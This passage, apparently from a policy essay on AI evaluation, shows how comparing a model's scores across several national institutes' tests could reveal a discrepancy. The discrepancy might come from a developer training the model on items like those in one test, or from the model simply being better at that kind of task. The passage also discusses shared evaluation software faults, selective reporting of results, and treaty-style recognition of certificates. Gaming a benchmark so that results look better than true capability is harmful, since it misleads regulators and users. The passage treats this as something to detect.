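Y would lead by 0.7 logits if A were the only official test, and X would lead by 0.1 if B were. Suppose each result has an independent standard uncertainty of 0.15 logits. A result's difference from its model's average then has a standard uncertainty of 0.15 × √(2/3), or about 0.12, so a difference of more than 0.24 needs an explanation. X's results agree with one another, but Y's are too far above its average on A and too far below it on B. Nobody would have seen this discrepancy if A were the only reference. Y's developer may have trained it on items like those in A, or Y may simply be better at that kind of task. Fresh items for A would help to separate the two explanations.

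The institutes would have to publish the differences for each model or family of models, because no single correction would suit them all. Running several tests also costs more than running one. Agreement between the tests would be less reassuring if they shared a fault. Several other national institutes already use AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, so an error in it could affect all their results in the same direction. Companies might also advertise only their best result unless the institutes required them to report every one.

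The institutes could start without a statute by signing an arrangement like the 1999 one. A government could later write it into law, for example by applying extra rules to any model that exceeded a threshold on at least two of the three tests. A developer could use a certificate from London in Washington only if the American government trusted the British testers. The testers would still need access to the models.
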